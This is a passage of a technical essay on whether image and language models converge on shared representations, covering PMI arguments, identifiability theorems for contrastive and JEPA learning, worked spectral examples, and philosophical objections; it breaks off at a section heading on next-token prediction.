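The world $Z$ enters the derivation only through the probabilities $P(a,b)$. Two collections with identical co-occurrence tables would lead to the same representation even if no common events had produced them. *Reality and Practice* therefore argues that the Platonic framing doesn't follow from the mathematics, though it accepts the observations of convergence. Huh and colleagues partly anticipate this objection in a footnote suggesting that the joint distribution of the observations could itself be the Platonic reality.

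PMI is also symmetric, so it contains no information about cause and effect. The PMI of rain and open umbrellas would be the same whichever caused the other. Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*, argues from such cases that observational data can't in general determine the effects of an intervention. This limits what the shared endpoint could represent, but two models could still converge on it. Thomas also suggests that the observed convergence may result from standard training methods and that training with explicit interventions might give a different result, but this hasn't been tested.

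### The colour experiment

Huh and colleagues tested the idea on colours, using people's judgements of similarity as a reference. They compared three learned arrangements of colours with CIELAB, a colour space in which equal distances are meant to match equally noticeable differences.

For vision, they sampled 300,000 pixel colours from the small photographs of CIFAR-10, taking colours that occurred within four pixels of each other. They calculated the PMI of each pair of colours and treated a high PMI as a short distance. For language, they used 20 colour words from a study in which 51 people had named 330 colour samples. They put each word into three short sentences, such as "This color is red", and averaged the embeddings. They did this separately with RoBERTa, a language model that learns to fill in hidden words, and SimCSE, a contrastively trained version of it.

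Huh and colleagues then looked for points in three dimensions that best preserved each set of distances, and kept the best of 1,000 attempts. They rotated, shifted, rescaled and, where necessary, reflected the result to match CIELAB. They avoided fitting a general linear map because it would distort distances and could easily overfit with only 20 words. The three arrangements looked roughly alike and resembled human colour perception. The paper shows them side by side but doesn't give a score for the match.

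The experiment makes it plausible that image statistics and language contain similar information about colour, but it is weaker evidence for the derivation. Huh and colleagues calculated the vision side's PMI directly from pixel counts, without a trained network. On the language side, RoBERTa isn't a contrastive learner, and SimCSE's positive pairs are two noisy encodings of the same sentence, so neither was trained on the co-occurrence of events in a time window. The similarities probably also have different causes in images and language. Neighbouring pixels often have similar colours because surfaces and shadows change gradually, whereas "red" and "orange" occur in similar sentences. Colours are also a favourable case, because a short word captures much of what matters about them.

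### Captions with more detail

If missing information breaks the one-to-one relation, fuller captions should bring the representations closer. Huh and colleagues took images with very detailed descriptions from the Densely Captioned Images dataset and asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to summarise each description in about 5, 10, 20 or 30 words, keeping as much important visual information as possible. They then measured how well language models' representations of the summaries matched vision models' representations of the images.

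The average neighbour score rose with caption length for the vision models they tested, with scores between about 0.06 and 0.22. This fits the explanation, as do Koepke and colleagues' later results with longer captions. But a longer caption both contains more visual information and gives the language model more words to average over, which might make the embedding less dependent on any single word. Adding words that don't describe the picture would help separate the two effects.

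### The limits Huh and colleagues concede

Huh and colleagues call PMI one concrete candidate for the endpoint, and in their summary of the paper they describe the analysis as "a starting point for a fuller theory". They acknowledge that the derivation strictly holds only for one-to-one observations, and that a more realistic account would have to allow for continuous worlds and random observations.

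Some information may be unique to one modality. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* gives two possible examples. Language may not be able to fully describe the experience of watching a total solar eclipse, and an image may not be able to convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". For such cases, the paper proposes a weaker hypothesis, that alignment is limited by how much information the two inputs share and by each model's capacity. It leaves open whether this limit matters much in practice, because CLIP learns only what images and captions have in common and still does well on many purely visual tasks.

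The weaker hypothesis doesn't explain convergence by itself. A cap on shared information limits how similar two models can be, but it doesn't make them reach that limit, as the example of $z$ and $z^3$ showed.

Huh and colleagues also restrict the hypothesis to systems that perform well on many tasks. A model that predicts protein structures and one that keeps a car in its lane may have little in common, and each may use shortcuts that don't reflect the wider world. Huh and colleagues had not yet seen as much convergence in robotics, which they attribute partly to expensive hardware and scarce data.

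"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" also concedes that some convergence could come from the people who build the models. Researchers often aim for human-like reasoning and performance, and they favour designs that run well on the available computers. Both habits could make models more alike even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

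## Could both models be recovering the same hidden causes?

An image model and a text model could also match without sharing an objective if each recovers the hidden variables behind its data. Reizinger and colleagues call this structural kind of identifiability "absolute". How closely the models agree depends on how precisely they recover the variables. Recovery up to a rotation would give a perfect neighbour score, but models that recover the variables only up to some invertible function could arrange the world states very differently.

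### Why unlabelled data aren't enough

Independent component analysis (ICA) is the problem of recovering independent hidden variables from observations that mix them, as when several microphones record several speakers at once. If the mixing is linear, the variables can be recovered as long as at most one of them is Gaussian. If the mixing can be any smooth invertible function, independence isn't enough to recover them.

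*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) traces this result to a construction that Darmois published in 1952. Take data with two coordinates, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and replace $x_2$ by its rank among all cases with the same $x_1$:

$$r(x_1,x_2)=P(X_2<x_2\mid X_1=x_1).$$

The rank $r$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever $x_1$ is, so $x_1$ and $r$ are independent. Together they determine the data, so we could mistake them for the hidden variables. But starting the same construction from some other combination of $x_1$ and $x_2$ gives a different pair of independent variables.

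Two models can fit their data perfectly and still disagree about which hidden states are close. Suppose the true hidden variables are two independent standard normal numbers, plotted as a point in the plane. We then rotate each point around the origin by an angle of $\pi(r-1)$, where $r$ is its distance from the origin. The distribution is rotationally symmetric, so this swirl leaves it unchanged, and the new coordinates are again independent. The point (1, 0) stays where it is, but (2, 0) moves to (−2, 0), so the distance between them grows from 1 to 3. An image model could recover the original coordinates while a text model recovered the swirled ones.

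*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) proves a general version. For any smooth distribution of two or more independent hidden variables, infinitely many generating processes produce the same observations from differently mixed variables, so even unlimited data can't distinguish them. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that the theorem doesn't account for any special structure in real data, which might still lead some training methods to the right variables.

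### Structure that makes recovery possible

Recovery theorems assume additional structure. In a video, for example, each hidden variable depends on its own past. Variables that are independent of one another must then be independent at every time lag, which rules out many false solutions. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (2018) generalises this to any additional observed quantity that influences the hidden variables, such as time or a label. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) instead restricts which hidden variables can affect which parts of the observation.

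These theorems typically do not determine the order of the variables, and they allow each variable to be distorted separately. One model could therefore recover a variable $z$ while another recovers $z^3$, as in the earlier example where the nearest neighbours differed.

Positive pairs provide another kind of structure, and many vision models already learn from them. If paired points are usually close together in the hidden space, the swirl becomes detectable. It increases the distance between (1, 0) and (1.2, 0) from 0.2 to about 0.7, so an objective that pulls pairs together would penalise the swirl.

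### How contrastive learning can invert the renderer

Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, turned this idea into a theorem. They assume the following:

- The hidden variables of an image form a point $z$ on the unit sphere in $N$ dimensions, and all points are equally likely.
- A renderer $g$ turns $z$ into an image and never produces the same image from two different points.
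- Given $z$, its positive partner $\tilde z$ has a probability density proportional to $\exp(\kappa z^\top\tilde z)$. This is the von Mises–Fisher distribution, a round bump centred on $z$ that gets narrower as $\kappa$ grows.
- The encoder $f$ is flexible enough to reach the minimum of the loss, and all its outputs have length $\sqrt{\tau\kappa}$.

The loss compares each positive partner with other images, called negatives, using the score $f(x)^\top f(\tilde x)/\tau$. The temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes between scores. The map from hidden variables to representations is $h=f\circ g$. The proof has three steps.

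**1. The loss becomes a cross-entropy.** As the number of negatives grows, the loss approaches, up to a constant, the cross-entropy between the true distribution of partners and the model's version,

$$q(\tilde z\mid z)=\frac{\exp\big(h(z)^\top h(\tilde z)/\tau\big)}{C(z)}.$$

Contrastive training thus fits a distribution over the hidden variables, although nobody observes them.

**2. The minimum preserves inner products.** Cross-entropy is lowest when the two distributions are equal. Taking logarithms gives

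$$\frac{h(z)^\top h(\tilde z)}{\tau}-\log C(z)=\kappa z^\top\tilde z-\log C_p,$$

where $C_p$ is the true distribution's normalising constant. If we set $\tilde z=z$, the first term on each side equals $\kappa$, so $C(z)=C_p$ for every $z$. The constants cancel, which leaves

$$h(z)^\top h(\tilde z)=\tau\kappa\,z^\top\tilde z.$$

**3. A map that preserves inner products is a rotation.** Let $e_1,\dots,e_N$ be perpendicular unit vectors in the hidden space. By step 2, the vectors $h(e_i)$ are also perpendicular, and each has length $r=\sqrt{\tau\kappa}$. The inner product of $h(z)$ with $h(e_i)$ is $r^2z_i$, which fixes every coordinate of $h(z)$. So $h(z)=rQz$, where the columns of $Q$ are the vectors $h(e_i)/r$.

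The encoder has therefore inverted the renderer, up to a rotation or reflection and a change of scale. Now suppose that captions come from the same $z$, and that a text encoder learns from its own positive pairs with a different $\kappa$. The text encoder recovers $r'Q'z$, so its neighbour score with the image encoder is 1, even though the two models had different training pairs and losses. The shared-optimum argument would not cover this case.

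### Recovery in experiments

Zimmermann and colleagues first used ten hidden variables, with a random neural network as the renderer. They measured recovery by $R^2$, the share of the true variables' variance that a linear function of the representation can predict. $R^2$ was 99.4% when the data met the assumptions and stayed above 98% when they changed the distributions of the variables and the pairs. It dropped sharply only when the images became more concentrated than the positive pairs, which made partners indistinguishable from negatives.

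They then rendered 250,000 pictures of a coloured object under a spotlight. Ten hidden variables set the object's position and rotation, the colours, and the light. The values of these variables lay in a box instead of on a sphere, so they used a version of the theorem for boxes.

| Distribution of positive pairs | Space of the encoder's outputs | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, as assumed | Box | 96.7% |
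| Laplace, not as assumed | Box | 96.9% |
| Normal | Sphere | 65.7% |
| Ordinary image alterations | Sphere | 45.5% |

The last row is closest to standard practice, since SimCLR uses such alterations and scales its outputs to a sphere. Forcing the box onto a sphere lowered the variance recovered linearly by about 31 percentage points, and replacing the designed pairs with altered copies lowered it by another 20. The theorem's result thus holds fairly well when the bump shape is wrong, but the usual method recovered less than half of the variance linearly, even in simple rendered scenes.

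### Recovery in a Gaussian world

Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, proved a similar result for LeJEPA, a JEPA that pulls positive pairs together while keeping its embeddings close to a standard Gaussian distribution. In their setting, the hidden variables are independent standard normal numbers, and the partner of $z$ is

$$z'=\rho z+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\eta,$$

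where $\eta$ is fresh Gaussian noise and $\rho$ lies between 0 and 1. Any coordinate of the representation splits into a linear part, a quadratic part and so on, with shares $w_1,w_2,\dots$ of its variance. Its correlation across positive pairs is

$$w_1\rho+w_2\rho^2+w_3\rho^3+\cdots\le\rho.$$

With $\rho=0.9$, a linear coordinate has a correlation of 0.9 and a purely cubic one has 0.73. The best representation is therefore linear, and the Gaussian constraint makes it a rotation or reflection. The swirl has the right distribution but isn't optimal because it isn't linear. The solution is the same for every $\rho$, so the representations of two modalities would still match even if their pairs had different amounts of noise.

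Klindt and colleagues also proved a converse: among worlds with independent variables, additive noise and the same distribution in both views, only Gaussian variables guarantee linear recovery. With other distributions, the training objective can favour a distorted version of a variable, and two datasets could lead to different distortions. They defend the Gaussian assumption by arguing that many relevant variables are sums of many small influences. This is plausible for some quantities, but not for a variable such as whether a photograph contains a dog.

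For imperfect training, they bound the squared error after the best rotation by

$$D+(\varepsilon+D)^2,\qquad D=\frac{\delta}{2\rho(1-\rho)},$$

where $\delta$ is the excess loss and $\varepsilon$ measures how far the embeddings' covariance is from the identity. Take 768 dimensions, $\rho=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0$. If the loss is 1% above its minimum, the bound is about 81, or roughly a tenth of the representation's total variance. At 5% it is about 1,860, more than the 1,536 that two unrelated representations would give. Real models may do much better than the bound, but it guarantees little unless training comes very close to the optimum.

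### The case for convergence in self-supervised vision

Reizinger and colleagues use results like these to argue that the Platonic hypothesis can hold in self-supervised learning, where models learn without labels. Identifiability theorems exist for several contrastive methods and for DIET, a simpler method that trains a network to recognise which training image an altered copy came from. Models trained on ImageNet with contrastive and non-contrastive methods often have similar representations, so the researchers suggest that some non-contrastive methods may be identifiable too, but they present this as an open question.

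DINOv2 belongs to the group for which guarantees are mostly missing. Its training depends on a teacher network, which current theory doesn't explain. Reizinger and colleagues also note that similarity is lower among vision transformers, the type of network that DINOv2 uses. They list further gaps between theory and practice:

- A round bump is a poor model of the large crops that successful training relies on.
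- Theorems rarely cover the effects of batch size or initial weights.
- Some dimensions of real representations collapse, which means that the model fails to learn certain hidden variables.
- Losses can level off near the optimum while small remaining differences still separate good representations from bad ones.

They call for a "Singular Identifiability Theory" to close these gaps, but the name so far stands for a research programme.

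Reizinger and colleagues concede that if the alterations change some hidden variables but not others, existing theorems may guarantee recovery only of the unchanged ones. They conclude that different sets of alterations can have different "Platonic ideals". This matters especially for comparisons with language. SimCLR, for instance, alters colours, which encourages the encoder to ignore them, while captions often mention them.

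### What language models might recover

Theorems about language models describe a different kind of recovery. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) assumes that discrete hidden concepts generate text. Under its conditions, a next-token predictor's representation is approximately a linear function of the log-probabilities of these concepts given the text so far. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) also studies recovering hidden concepts from next-token prediction. It assumes that swapping one possible next token for another hardly changes the concepts' probabilities.

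In the image theorems, the model recovers $z$ itself, so the two kinds of result can't simply be combined. For example, an image model might recover a scene's brightness while a language model recovers the log-odds that the scene is "bright". A linear map relates them only if the log-odds change linearly with brightness.

*Concept Component Analysis* also requires the text to leave almost no doubt about the concepts. The log-probabilities of all wrong concepts are then large negative numbers, so tiny differences in probability can have large effects, as with a language model's rare tokens. Even a language model that met the conditions could therefore arrange scenes differently from an image model that recovered $z$.

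### What captions and photographs leave out

So far, each observation has contained all the hidden variables. A typical caption, however, omits the viewpoint and the texture of surfaces, and a photograph may not show a person's name or the date. Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues (2023), in *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, allow for this by dividing the hidden variables into four parts:

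- content $c$, which is the same in both observations;
- style $s$, which influences both but may change between them, giving $\tilde s$;
- $m_1$, which affects only the image;
- $m_2$, which affects only the text.

The image is $x_1=f_1(c,s,m_1)$ and the text is $x_2=f_2(c,\tilde s,m_2)$. Two encoders, $g_1$ and $g_2$, learn together from matching pairs. With unlimited negatives, their loss behaves like

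$$\mathbb E\,\|g_1(x_1)-g_2(x_2)\|-\tfrac12\big(H(g_1(x_1))+H(g_2(x_2))\big),$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of how evenly the outputs are spread. The outputs lie in a cube with as many dimensions as there are content variables.

When the loss is at its minimum, the two encoders' outputs are identical for every pair. The image encoder can't use the viewpoint, because the text encoder has no way to match it. It can't use style either, because style may differ within a pair. The entropy terms force the outputs to fill the whole cube, which requires using all the content variables. Each encoder's output is therefore an invertible function of $c$ alone. Two encoders trained together learn the same function of $c$, but another training run could produce a different one.

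Daunhawer and colleagues tested this with rendered scenes and short descriptions. The image and the text both gave the object's shape and position, and the encoders represented these well unless the representation was too small. The descriptions never mentioned the object's rotation, the spotlight's position or the background colour, and the image encoder discarded most of this information at every representation size. Object colour counted as style because the text used varying colour names, but it was still encoded when the representation was large enough. The text encoder also kept some information about phrasing. A classifier could identify which of five phrasings a description used with 48–80% accuracy, compared with about 20% by guessing.

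Daunhawer and colleagues attribute the phrasing result to the choice of phrasing being discrete, which violates the theorem's assumption that variables are continuous. This weakness matters for real text, which consists of discrete words.

### Recovery without pairs

CLIP is trained jointly in a similar way. DINOv2 and an ordinary language model are not trained on image-text pairs, so nothing in their training separates what images and text share from what appears in only one of them. DINOv2 can use any feature that two crops of a photograph share, including textures that no caption would mention, while a language model benefits from representing grammar and dates.

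Even perfect recovery would then produce only partial agreement. Suppose that the image model recovers $p$ shared variables and $q_1$ that appear only in images, and that the text model recovers the same $p$ and $q_2$ that appear only in text. If all of them are independent and have equal variance, linear CKA is

$$\frac{p}{\sqrt{(p+q_1)(p+q_2)}}.$$

With 10 shared, 30 image-only and 10 text-only variables, CKA is 0.35. If fuller captions describe 10 of the image-only variables, CKA rises to 0.58. This fits the finding that detailed captions raise alignment but leave a gap, provided that some visual detail is never described.

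Under the same formula, the effect of scale is uncertain, because a better image model might recover more image-only detail, which would lower the score. With 10 shared and 10 text-only variables, increasing the number of image-only variables, $q_1$, from 10 to 30 reduces CKA from 0.5 to 0.35. Better recovery therefore produces convergence only if models gain shared variables faster than private ones, or give the shared ones more variance.

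Shang and colleagues found that, after whitening and a fitted rotation, directions between photographs had an average cosine of 0.31 with directions between their captions. That could happen if 31% of the dimensions matched perfectly and the rest not at all, as in this toy model, or if every dimension matched weakly, which would count against perfect recovery. Measuring the correlation in each dimension separately, on new pairs, would distinguish the two.

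*A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) describes a similar division for human languages, with hidden variables arranged in a hierarchy. The rules at the upper levels share some components across languages, while those at the lower levels are specific to each language. The model infers the variables upwards from the words so far, then works back down to predict the next word. This could explain why multilingual models represent a sentence and its translation similarly but still keep information about the language. Photographs and captions might share upper levels in the same way, but the theory assumes that common upper levels exist, so it can't show that they do.

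### Would the models have recovered reality?

If two models recovered the same variables, the Platonic conclusion would seem to follow, though philosophers of science disagree about what such a result would mean. *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025) applies their terms to neural networks. It distinguishes structural realism, the view that structures exist in nature and science discovers them, from structural idealism, the view that people impose structures on experience to organise and predict it. Researchers who speak of discovering the factors behind the data lean towards realism, and those who treat representations as products of an architecture and a loss towards idealism.

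Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that identifiability theory needs no privileged list of hidden entities. A theorem picks out a class of descriptions that preserve certain relations, as Cartesian and polar coordinates describe the same geometry. On their reading, the "true" variables in a theorem are a formal reference for stating which distinctions the data can reveal. The assumptions about how the data were generated determine what counts as an interesting feature, such as independence or sensitivity to interventions.

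They add that which distinctions can be drawn depends on which interactions are available. Two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. Likewise, a dataset in which sentiment and topic always change together can't show that they are separate variables.

In the theorem by Zimmermann and colleagues, even the distance between two states depends on how positive pairs are made. States are close if that process often links them. Developers of vision models influence the process by choosing how to crop and recolour photographs, so the recovered geometry partly reflects their choices. Agreement with a language model is informative because text isn't produced by cropping or recolouring, so relations that appear in both models are less likely to come from those choices alone.

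On the structuralist reading, we still have to specify which relations count. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* observes that researchers testing the Platonic hypothesis have so far decided this by default when they chose a similarity measure.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, raise a different objection, which would apply even to a perfect score. They draw on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem. Suppose dogs usually activate some state in a system, but a horse in poor light does too. We would like to say that the state represents dogs and the horse causes an error. But the pattern of causes fits equally well with a state that represents "dog or badly lit horse", so it can't determine what the state represents.

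Similarity scores have the same limitation because they compare patterns of activation, so if two models both place badly lit horses among the dogs, their score goes up. Landau and Keren conclude that the evidence supports only a weaker claim, that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. They accept that one can read the Platonic hypothesis more modestly, as convergence on a shared statistical model, but they object to the stronger claim that models recover the structure of reality.

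Some philosophers hold that a state represents whatever evolution gave it the function of indicating. Nicholas Shea's version also allows learning to assign functions, so it could apply to neural networks. To apply it, researchers would have to examine how later parts of a network use a state and how that state contributes to success at a task.

Landau and Keren also present the calibration results of Gröger and colleagues as a practical consequence of the disjunction problem. The connection is weak because shuffling captions removes similarity that arises by chance, but two models with a high calibrated score could still share the confusion about horses.

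### Agreement from a shared bias

Models can also agree because the same distortion affects both datasets. Suppose that wolves and dogs appear equally often on snow and on grass, but people mostly photograph and write about wolves on snow and dogs on grass:

| | World | Photographs and texts |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf on snow | 25% | 40% |
| Wolf on grass | 25% | 10% |
| Dog on snow | 25% | 10% |
| Dog on grass | 25% | 40% |

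The pointwise mutual information of wolves and snow is zero in the world but $\log(0.4/0.25)\approx0.47$ in both datasets. Two models that learned these statistics perfectly would agree with each other and be wrong about wolves in the same way. More data of the same kind would only make them more consistent. The hidden variables in a recovery theorem are the ones that generated the training data, including the habits of photographers and writers, so recovering them wouldn't correct the error either.

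The two modalities aren't fully independent in practice. ImageNet's categories are mostly English nouns from WordNet, a lexical database, and most of DINOv2's training images come from ImageNet or resemble pictures in it. Language therefore influenced which photographs DINOv2 learned from, even though its training used no captions.

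## When do separately trained encoders provably share one optimum?

Two encoders that never process the same kind of input can still have the same optimum if their training pairs link the same world states with the same probabilities. Balestriero and LeCun proved this in October 2026 for JEPAs, which learn from positive pairs. Their proof doesn't depend on how those states produce images and sentences, as long as different states produce different images and different sentences. The proof also assumes that the optimum is unique, and most of the criticism concerns that assumption.

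### Two modalities, one problem

The world has a finite set of states. State $z$ occurs with probability $p(z)$, and modality $m$ turns it into an observation $g_m(z)$. To make a positive pair, we draw two states $(z,z')$ from a symmetric distribution $\pi$ with marginal $p$ and observe both in the same modality. The image encoder therefore learns from pairs of images and the text encoder from pairs of texts.

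An encoder $f_m$ with $k$ output numbers minimises

$$\mathcal L_m(f_m)=\mathbb E_{(z,z')\sim\pi}\,\big\|f_m(g_m(z))-f_m(g_m(z'))\big\|^2+\Omega.$$

The term $\Omega$ prevents collapse and depends only on how the embeddings are distributed. In the version with the fullest guarantees, $\Omega$ is a strict whitening constraint, meaning each coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1 and no two coordinates are correlated.

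Theorem 1 concerns the function $h=f_m\circ g_m$, which takes a world state directly to its embedding. The proof is short.

1. Different states give different observations, so we can undo $g_m$. Every function $h$ on states corresponds to exactly one encoder, namely the one that assigns $h(z)$ to the observation $g_m(z)$.
2. The objective depends on $f_m$ only through $h$. The squared distance is $\|h(z)-h(z')\|^2$, and the embeddings have the distribution of $h(z)$. So $\mathcal L_m(f_m)=\mathcal L_\pi(h)$, and the right-hand side is the same for images and text.
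3. Suppose that every minimiser of $\mathcal L_\pi$ is a rotation $Qh^*$ of one function $h^*$. Then the image encoder gives $Q_1h^*(z)$ and the text encoder gives $Q_2h^*(z)$. For an image $x$ and a caption $y$ of the same state,

$$f_{\text{text}}(y)=Q_2Q_1^\top f_{\text{img}}(x).$$

A rendering only changes the coordinates in which a state appears, so it cannot affect the optimum. The argument holds for any number of modalities and any architectures, provided each encoder can represent every function on the states. This assumption also removes any influence of architecture on the solution, but architecture does affect the solution in real training.

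### Uniqueness from a spectral gap

Step 3 assumes uniqueness. Proposition 1 proves it for the whitened objective under one condition. Since every coordinate $h_j$ has variance 1, the expected squared distance expands to

$$\mathbb E_\pi\|h(z)-h(z')\|^2=2k-2\sum_{j=1}^k\mathbb E_\pi\big[h_j(z)\,h_j(z')\big].$$

Minimising the loss therefore means finding $k$ uncorrelated coordinates whose values are as strongly correlated as possible across positive pairs.

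The candidates come from the operator $T$ that replaces a function's value at $z$ by its average over the partners of $z$:

$$(Th)(z)=\mathbb E_\pi[h(z')\mid z].$$

An eigenfunction of $T$ is a function that this averaging only multiplies by a number, its eigenvalue, which equals the function's correlation across pairs. The constant function has eigenvalue 1, but the mean-zero requirement excludes it. The remaining eigenvalues, in decreasing order, are $\mu_1\ge\mu_2\ge\dots$. By Ky Fan's maximum principle (1949), the correlations of $k$ uncorrelated coordinates sum to at most $\mu_1+\dots+\mu_k$, and reach this total only if the coordinates span the eigenfunctions of the $k$ largest eigenvalues.

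If there is a spectral gap, meaning $\mu_k>\mu_{k+1}$, only one such space exists. Any two sets of whitened coordinates for that space differ only by a rotation or reflection, so the optimum is unique up to that transformation. If $\mu_k=\mu_{k+1}$, the optimum can include either eigenfunction, so it is no longer unique in this sense.

### A world with four states

Take a dog, a wolf, a car and a truck, all equally common. Given one member of a positive pair, the other has these probabilities:

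| | Dog | Wolf | Car | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Wolf | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Car | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Truck | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The animals form one cluster and the vehicles another. Apart from the constant, the eigenfunctions are:

| Eigenvalue | Dog | Wolf | Car | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.3 | 1.41 | −1.41 | 0 | 0 |
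| 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 1.41 | −1.41 |

For the cluster function, for instance, the average over the dog's partners is $0.6+0.3-0.05-0.05=0.8$.

With $k=1$, the gap is $0.8-0.3=0.5$, and the optimum is the first row or its negative. An image encoder and a text encoder trained on such pairs would learn only to tell animals from vehicles, and their embeddings would be identical up to a change of sign.

With $k=2$, the second and third eigenvalues are tied. The image encoder could use its second coordinate to separate dog from wolf and give car and truck the same embedding. The text encoder could do the reverse. Both would have the lowest possible loss, $2(1-0.8)+2(1-0.3)=1.8$. After the best rotation, the expected squared distance between their embeddings would still be 2, halfway between 0 for perfect agreement and 4 for unrelated encoders. Their CKA would be 0.5.

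With $k=3$, the optimum is unique again, but only because three coordinates span every centred function on four states. Whitening then puts the states at the corners of a regular tetrahedron, where the dog is as close to the truck as to the wolf. Any other pair probabilities would give the same tetrahedron, so the two encoders would match perfectly but share no information about which states are alike.

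Whitening also makes the representation depend on the frequencies $p(z)$. In a representation with as many dimensions as possible, a state's squared distance from the origin is $1/p(z)-1$, which is 3 for a state with probability 1/4 and 99 for one with probability 1/100. If trucks were rare in text but common in photographs, the text encoder would place them farther from the origin than the image encoder would. Theorem 1 therefore assumes that images and text depict each state equally often, an assumption that the theorem for next-token prediction does not make.

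### When the pairs differ

If images and text link states with different probabilities, $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, they no longer share an objective. Theorem 2 bounds the damage for the whitened version. Put the pair probabilities into matrices with entries

$$K_m(z,z')=\frac{\pi_m(z,z')}{\sqrt{p(z)\,p(z')}}.$$

If $\Phi_1$ and $\Phi_2$ are the two optimal representations, then

$$\min_Q\Big(\mathbb E\,\|\Phi_1(z)-Q\Phi_2(z)\|^2\Big)^{1/2}\le\frac{2\sqrt2}{\delta}\,\min\Big(\sqrt k\,\|K_1-K_2\|_2,\;\|K_1-K_2\|_F\Big).$$

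Here $\|\cdot\|_2$ is the largest singular value and $\delta$ is the spectral gap $\mu_k-\mu_{k+1}$ of $K_2$. The inequality follows from the Davis–Kahan theorem, which limits how far eigenvectors can rotate when a matrix changes slightly.

In the four-state world with $k=1$, a mismatch of 0.01 in the largest singular value allows an error of at most 0.06, compared with 1.41 for unrelated encoders. If the eigenvalue gap were 0.01 instead of 0.5, the bound would be 2.8 and guarantee nothing. Gaps that small are plausible. A thousand eigenvalues spread evenly between 0 and 1 would be 0.001 apart, and a gap of that size multiplies any mismatch by almost 3,000. The bound is also pessimistic. In 300 random pairs of worlds, Balestriero and LeCun found errors of at most 18% of the bound.

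Identical pair probabilities are sufficient but not necessary for a shared optimum. Suppose the text pairs show the same state with probability 0.5, the cluster partner with probability 0.3, and each of the other two states with probability 0.1. The leading eigenvalue falls from 0.8 to 0.6, but its eigenfunction is still the contrast between animals and vehicles, so the two encoders agree exactly at $k=1$.

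Now suppose that the text pairs things by place. Writers mention dogs with cars, since both are common in towns, and wolves with logging trucks. If the probabilities are otherwise the same, the text encoder's optimum is 1 for the dog and the car and −1 for the wolf and the truck. The spectral gap is 0.5, as it is for the image encoder, so this optimum is also unique, but its correlation with the image encoder's optimum is zero.

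Even without a gap at $k$, a large gap further up the list makes the directions above it unique as a group. Both optima at $k=2$ contained the contrast between animals and vehicles and differed only in the rest. Models could therefore share their leading directions but differ in the finer ones. Koepke and colleagues measured this pattern in real vision and language models.

### Directions spent on nuisance

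A photograph shows more than the state its caption describes. Balestriero and LeCun add a nuisance $v$, such as the lighting of a photograph or the wording of a caption. This nuisance is independent of the state $z$ and of the other modality's nuisance, and the observation becomes $g_m(z,v)$.

Theorem 3 gives the cost of encoding nuisance. For an encoder $f$, let $C_f$ be the covariance matrix of its average embedding for each state. If $f$ ignores nuisance, this is the full covariance, which whitening sets to the identity. If one coordinate records only lighting, that coordinate contributes nothing. The scene-explained fraction is

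$$\rho(f)=\frac{\operatorname{tr}\big(C_f^{1/2}\big)}{k}.$$

For any two centred and whitened encoders, whatever their training,

$$\min_Q\mathbb E\,\|f_1(x_1)-Qf_2(x_2)\|^2\ge2k\big(1-\min(\rho(f_1),\rho(f_2))\big).$$

Once the state is fixed, the photograph's lighting and the caption's wording are independent, so the two embeddings can correlate only through the state. If the state accounts for 81% of the variance in every coordinate of one encoder, $\rho$ is at most 0.9 for the pair and the error is at least $0.2k$, compared with $2k$ for unrelated encoders.

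The positive pairs determine whether an encoder learns to record nuisance. Balestriero and LeCun call pairs "good views" if the two members have independent nuisances, as two separately written captions of one scene would. "Bad views" are two corruptions of a single observation, such as two crops of one photograph, and share most of its nuisance. Proposition 3 gives the eigenvalues for both kinds. If a state feature has correlation $\alpha$ across a pair and a nuisance feature has correlation $\beta$, their product has correlation $\alpha\beta$. The encoder keeps the $k$ features with the highest correlations, whether they are state features, nuisance features or products of the two.

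Suppose photographs in the four-state world are equally likely to be bright or dark, and two crops of the same photograph have the same brightness 95% of the time.

| Feature | Correlation, bad views | Correlation, good views |
|---|---|---|
| Bright or dark | 0.9 | 0 |
| Animal or vehicle | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Product of these two | 0.72 | 0 |
| Dog or wolf | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Car or truck | 0.3 | 0.3 |

With $k=1$, the image encoder learns to separate animals from vehicles if the views are good, but learns only brightness if they are bad, because brightness is the easiest way to match two crops. With $k=3$ and bad views, it uses two of its three dimensions for features that involve brightness, so its error against any caption encoder is at least 4 out of 6. Developers can reduce this effect by randomly changing each crop's brightness, which lowers $\beta$, but they have to know which features are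 nuisances.

The example treats state and nuisance as separate, but Theorem 4 covers positives that mix them. An encoder trained on such positives learns approximately the leading eigenfunctions of the links that the corruptions create between states. Cropping, for example, links two photographs if the same crop could have come from either. These links depend on how densely the data cover each state, so the developer doesn't choose $\pi$ directly, and nothing makes $\pi$ the same for images and text.

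DINOv2's crops are bad views by this definition, so Theorem 1 does not predict that DINOv2 matches a text encoder. Gokmen, Klusty and colleagues (2026) interpret the theorem the same way in *DuoJEPA*. They found a strong rotational relation between the embedding spaces of two encoders when a shared loss term connected the encoders during training. The relation was much weaker without that term, which is consistent with the theorem because their encoders also learned from parts of one observation.

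### Next-token prediction as a JEPA

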